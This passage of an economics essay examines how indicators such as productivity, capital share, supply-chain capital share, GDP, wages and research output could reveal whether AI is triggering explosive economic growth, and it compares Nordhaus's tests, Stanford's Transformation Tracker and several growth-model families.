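The capital share alone isn't enough to reject the model. With σ at 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labor's grows one-fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. If machines improve by 10 percent a year and their number grows by 3 percent, effective capital grows by 13 percent and the ratio by 2.6 percent. Starting from 40 percent, capital's share would then rise by about 0.6 points a year, close to the rise Nordhaus measured. But output per worker would grow by about 5 percent a year, far faster than in the US record, so most of the evidence against the model comes from the productivity test.

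Nordhaus's results reject only one model of a singularity. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, accepts those results but points out that there are many other ways to model a singularity.

### When there is no trend to extrapolate

In Nordhaus's simulation σ never changes, so the signs build up over decades. But if explosive growth begins only when machines can do the last few essential tasks, there may be few signs beforehand. Nordhaus gives the example of a plane, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and going from one to none makes it infinite. Someone who had seen only the first step would probably expect another doubling.

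*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows how this could happen to a whole economy. In its model, machines become more productive as data accumulate, and output becomes infinite in finite time. The model doesn't require capital and labor to be substitutes today, because machines' ability to replace people *within* tasks matters more as machines improve. Nordhaus's first test could therefore come out negative shortly before the explosion.

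Nordhaus's tests are decent evidence against a gradual takeoff already under way in 2014, but much weaker evidence against a takeoff that depends on crossing a threshold.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) revives the tests with the Transformation Tracker, a set of 12 US indicators. The team includes Erik Brynjolfsson and Philip Trammell, whose work on the J-curve and full automation came up earlier.

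The Tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's signs: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It drops σ because estimates are hard to update and interpret. It also drops unmeasured productivity growth because there is no regular source for it, though the lab plans to build one.

The third sign it drops is the capital-output ratio, because a takeoff could move it in either direction. Companies may install many machines before those machines produce much, which raises the ratio. Once machines do most of the work, each one produces more, and the ratio falls. If an economy reinvests 25 percent of output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, growth of 30 percent a year requires capital worth only about 0.7 years' output, compared with the three years' output that the earlier examples used for today's economy. Nordhaus counted a falling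 ratio as evidence against a singularity, but it could eventually be a sign of one.

The most original addition is the supply-chain capital share, the fraction of a product's price that goes to owners rather than workers across its whole supply chain. Suppose a chip sells for $100. The chipmaker pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $50 on supplies. The suppliers pay $30 of that to workers and keep $20 for their owners. Owners receive $50, so the share is 50 percent. If the chipmaker replaced its whole workforce with machines it owned, the share would rise to 70 percent. It would reach 100 percent only if the suppliers, and their suppliers, needed no workers either, at which point machines could make more machines without human labor.

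A chipmaker can also raise this share by charging more. A higher profit margin gives owners a larger part of each dollar even if no work is automated, so researchers also need to look at prices.

Stanford compares each indicator with its own past. It fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, and estimates how far the indicator strays from the trend and how long it takes to return. It then uses these estimates to simulate many versions of the years since 2019, with the indicator varying around its 2010 trend level. The indicator counts as strong evidence of a transformation if its latest one-year average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, mild evidence if it is from the 80th to the 95th, and contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th. Because shares of income or capital cannot exceed 100 percent, Stanford measures them on a scale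 where a rise from 40 to 50 percent counts as much as one from 90 to 93.

These were the verdicts on July 1, 2026:

| Verdict | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Ten-year real interest rate; computers and similar equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
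| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labor productivity and energy use; supply-chain capital share in electronics; highest supply-chain capital share in any industry |
| Contradictory evidence | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports no decisive evidence of a transformation. In May, when the lab still called the project the Takeoff Tracker, it had rated two indicators strong, three mild and seven neutral.

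The "strong" rating is misleading because it compares each indicator with its 2010 level. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997 and usually strays from its trend by about 1 point. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level and would rate as strong evidence, even though it had only continued a trend that predates modern AI. Both of the strong indicators are continuing old trends like this. Stanford chose the method deliberately because it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence too, but a trend that began in the 1990s is weak evidence about whether AI has changed anything. Even if nothing had changed and no indicator had a trend, we would still expect two or three of the 12 to rate as mild or strong by chance.

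The neutral ratings seem more informative to me than the strong ones would be to a believer in an early takeoff. They reflect output and productivity growing at ordinary rates, and a supply-chain capital share in electronics that is flat or slightly falling during an enormous boom in chips.

### What each kind of model predicts

The models fall roughly into four families. In models of limited task gains, such as Acemoglu's, AI makes a modest set of tasks cheaper. In weak-link models, such as Jones and Tonetti's, machines take over more and more tasks, but the tasks still done by humans limit output. In a third family, capital replaces labor, so an economy can grow by building more machines. In research-feedback models, such as the one by Davidson and colleagues, better AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

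The second column of the table shows the predictions the families share for the period before a takeoff. The other columns show what each family predicts would happen as AI became highly capable. The first family predicts no takeoff.

| Measure | Before a takeoff | Limited task gains | Weak links | Capital replaces labor | Research feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | All agree: close to normal | Slightly higher for a decade | Rises over decades | May stay close to normal | Rises sharply, first in software and chips |
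| Labor share | Most agree: fairly steady; Nordhaus's model: slow fall | Little change | Well above zero while essential tasks need people | Falls toward zero | Falls once production is automated too |
| Computing's share of spending as its price falls | Most agree: small; Nordhaus's model: slow rise | Little change | Falls, unless computers take over new tasks | Rises a lot | Rises, first in research budgets |
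| Supply-chain capital share of chips | Most agree: fairly flat | Little change | Rises but stays below 100% | Approaches 100% | Rises only if chip production is automated |
| Real interest rates | No clear prediction | Little change | Modest rise | Large rise, unless savings grow too | Large rise, if investors expect fast growth |
| Research output per unit of human and computing input | All agree: falls as ideas get harder to find | Keeps falling | Keeps falling, perhaps more slowly | Not decisive | Rises if the feedback is strong enough |

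The first row is easy to misread. Suppose capital receives 95 percent of income, the number of workers is constant, and capital and output both grow by 30 percent a year. Capital then accounts for 28.5 percentage points of output growth, leaving TFP growth of only 1.5 percent. An economist watching only TFP could miss this takeoff, but it would show up in output growth and the labor share.

Interest rates are less useful than the table might suggest, because it is disputed whether AI would raise or lower them. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) argues that AI capital shifts income toward owners who save much of it, which lowers interest rates over time. High rates would still be some evidence of expected growth, but ordinary rates are compatible with all four families of models.

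Computing's share of spending is a more direct test of weak links. Nordhaus looked at 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929 and found that those with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share, which slowed total consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But six categories related to information technology gained share as a group while their prices fell, though Nordhaus found no consistent pattern among them. For AI, the best measure would be what customers pay to use it, because the AI companies' own spending on data centers mostly reflects what they hope customers will pay later.

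### Why the families look alike until late

Economists choose the parameters of all these models to match the same history, so the models give similar results for the recent past. Their forecasts for the near future are also similar, because a small difference in the strength of a feedback loop takes a long time to show up in slow-moving data.

Statistical agencies could not reliably distinguish an economy just above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from one just below it, even after fifty years. If each 1 percent improvement in technology raises the yearly amount of new progress by 1.1 percent in the first economy and 0.9 percent in the second, growth speeds up forever in the first and fades in the second. But if technology starts out growing by 1.3 percent a year in both, fifty years later it is growing by 1.4 percent in the first and 1.2 percent in the second.

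The same gap appears much sooner in software. If efficiency initially triples each year, then after two years it is growing about fourfold a year in the first case and 2.5-fold in the second. Research data could therefore, in principle, separate the models decades before GDP data could. But estimates of software progress vary so widely that someone would have to measure it the same way every year and look for a change in its growth rate.

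In the model by Davidson and colleagues, the threshold is about 13 percent automation in every sector. Crossing it wouldn't produce any visible event, because an economy at 14 percent would look almost identical to one at 12 percent for a while.

### How much warning would GDP give?

How much warning GDP would give depends on the path of growth. Suppose annual growth typically strays from its average by 1.5 percentage points. A ten-year average then strays by about half a point, so it can reliably reveal a rise of about one point. In the hyperbolic economy described at the beginning, which starts at 2 percent growth and reaches infinite output in year 50, the ten-year average passes 3 percent in year 22. Growth doesn't reach 20 percent until year 45, so GDP would give more than two decades of warning. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues lasts only six years, so a ten-year average would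 be useless there.

A takeoff could also start in a sector too small to noticeably affect GDP growth. Suppose a fully automated industrial sector produces 0.1 percent of GDP and doubles every year, about the pace calculated in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. It adds 0.1 points to growth in its first year, 1.6 points in its fifth and 6.4 points in its seventh. By the time the effect was clearly larger than ordinary fluctuations in growth, the sector would be only a couple of years from transforming the economy. Statisticians could detect the takeoff earlier if they reported the sector separately, because its supply-chain capital share would be close to 100 percent from the start.

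Davidson makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution, when manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the effect on GDP was noticeable. He expects broad measures such as the capital share to give more warning than GDP, data on information technology to give more still, and data on machine learning to give the most. Davidson lowered his estimate of the probability of explosive growth before 2040 in response to Nordhaus's results, but hardly changed his estimate for 2050 to 2100.

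GDP may also understate a takeoff already under way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that physical output is easier to measure, because falling prices shrink the fast-growing industries' weight in GDP and new products are hard to value. For example, if an industry's output grew tenfold while its share of spending fell steadily from 5 percent to 1 percent, GDP would rise by only about 6 percent. This is partly reasonable, since GDP weights goods by what people pay for a little more of them, and people with plenty of manufactured goods may not care much about having more. But counting factories or robots directly is a better way to measure how fast they are multiplying.

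Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028, as large as normal growth. The missing income might also help explain why the supply-chain capital share in electronics looks so flat.

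Official productivity figures come out weeks after a quarter ends, and statisticians often revise them later. Stanford's one-year averages reduce this noise but respond more slowly to changes. If growth jumped from 2 to 4 percent in January, the average would be only 3 percent at the end of June.

### Wages, adoption and science

AI Frontiers proposes three indicators besides GDP, starting with relative wages. Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones that depend on context, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. If AI can do only the easy tasks, copywriters' wages should fall while those of nurses, teachers and electricians hold steady. If AI is also learning the hard tasks, the wage gaps between occupations should shrink.

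But wage gaps could also shrink because copywriters retrain as nurses, which would push down nurses' wages even if AI never treated a patient. AI Frontiers therefore suggests looking for changes faster than retraining and relicensing could explain. Tracking the number of nurses would also help, because if wages and employment both fell, demand for human nurses must have fallen. The average wage is a much poorer guide, since Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall even under full automation.

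AI Frontiers recommends watching whether AI adoption spreads from technology and finance into regulated industries that employ many people, such as health care. In May 2026, fewer than 10 percent of firms used AI in most US sectors. A rise in these regulated industries would show that licensing and liability rules are not a firm barrier, but it wouldn't show that AI had replaced anyone, so how people use AI also matters. Stanford's payroll data suggest one way to measure this. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has shrunk or grown more slowly in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but shows no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work with it.

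In science, the proposed signs include more patents per research dollar, less time between starting a project and filing the first patent, and a higher success rate in clinical trials. Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar were rising long before modern AI, so only a break from that trend would be useful evidence. AI could also make patents easier to write without making inventions better. The success rate in clinical trials is harder to inflate because the drug has to work, but trials take years.

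According to AI Frontiers, the most important sign is research output that grows with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers. This sign could still mislead if nobody counts the computing. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as the average growth of all its inputs, weighted by spending on each. Suppose a company spends 30 percent of its research budget on people, 60 percent on computing for experiments and 10 percent on running AI researchers. If its staff grows by half in one year, its experiments double and its use of AI researchers grows tenfold, total research effort grows about 2.2-fold.

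Now suppose that software efficiency, which had been tripling every year, grows sixfold in that year. Progress is then 63 percent faster on a logarithmic scale. Staff grew by only 50 percent, so progress per employee has risen, and the company might announce that AI is improving itself. But progress per unit of *all* inputs has fallen by about a quarter, so the speedup came mostly from buying more of every input.

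The computing that AI companies use to run coding models internally is their fastest-growing research input and the hardest to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used this way had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends on it. They ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest a cheap survey to help show whether computing is a bottleneck. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

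### The observations that would matter most

An observation should change our minds only to the extent that the models give it different probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that research feedback is strong enough to cause a takeoff. If an observation is five times as likely under that model as under the others, the chance rises to about 56 percent. Another year of 2 percent growth might be 90 percent likely under that model and 95 percent likely under the others, so it would lower the chance only to 19 percent.

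The observation I would most want concerns an AI company whose staff and computing had stopped growing.

If AI software kept improving faster and faster for a year or two after inputs stopped growing, research feedback would become a much more likely explanation. If progress slowed soon after that point, the recent acceleration probably came from spending, and the case for an explosion in software alone would be much weaker.

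The best evidence that capital was replacing labor in physical production would be if the capital share across the chip or robot supply chain climbed toward 100 percent while chip or robot prices fell. Falling prices would make higher profit margins an unlikely explanation for the rising share. If the output of chips and robots multiplied but employment along the supply chain grew nearly as fast, people would still be the bottleneck.

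The share of total spending that goes to AI as it gets cheaper would help distinguish weak-link models from more explosive ones. If that share kept rising for years, well beyond the technology industry, it would mean that AI was either a good substitute for other inputs or constantly taking over new tasks. If the share rose and then shrank, as computing's did after the dot-com boom, that would favor weak-link models.

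Evidence against a takeoff will take longer to collect, since most of the models allow for a slow start. The most convincing evidence would be several years in which output still grew by about 2 percent a year even though AI and robots could do most jobs at lower cost than people and firms used them widely. Rapidly rising pay in the few occupations that still needed people would strengthen the case for weak links. Slow growth is much weaker evidence if machines still can't do most physical work or most firms barely use them, because every family of models predicts slow growth under those conditions.
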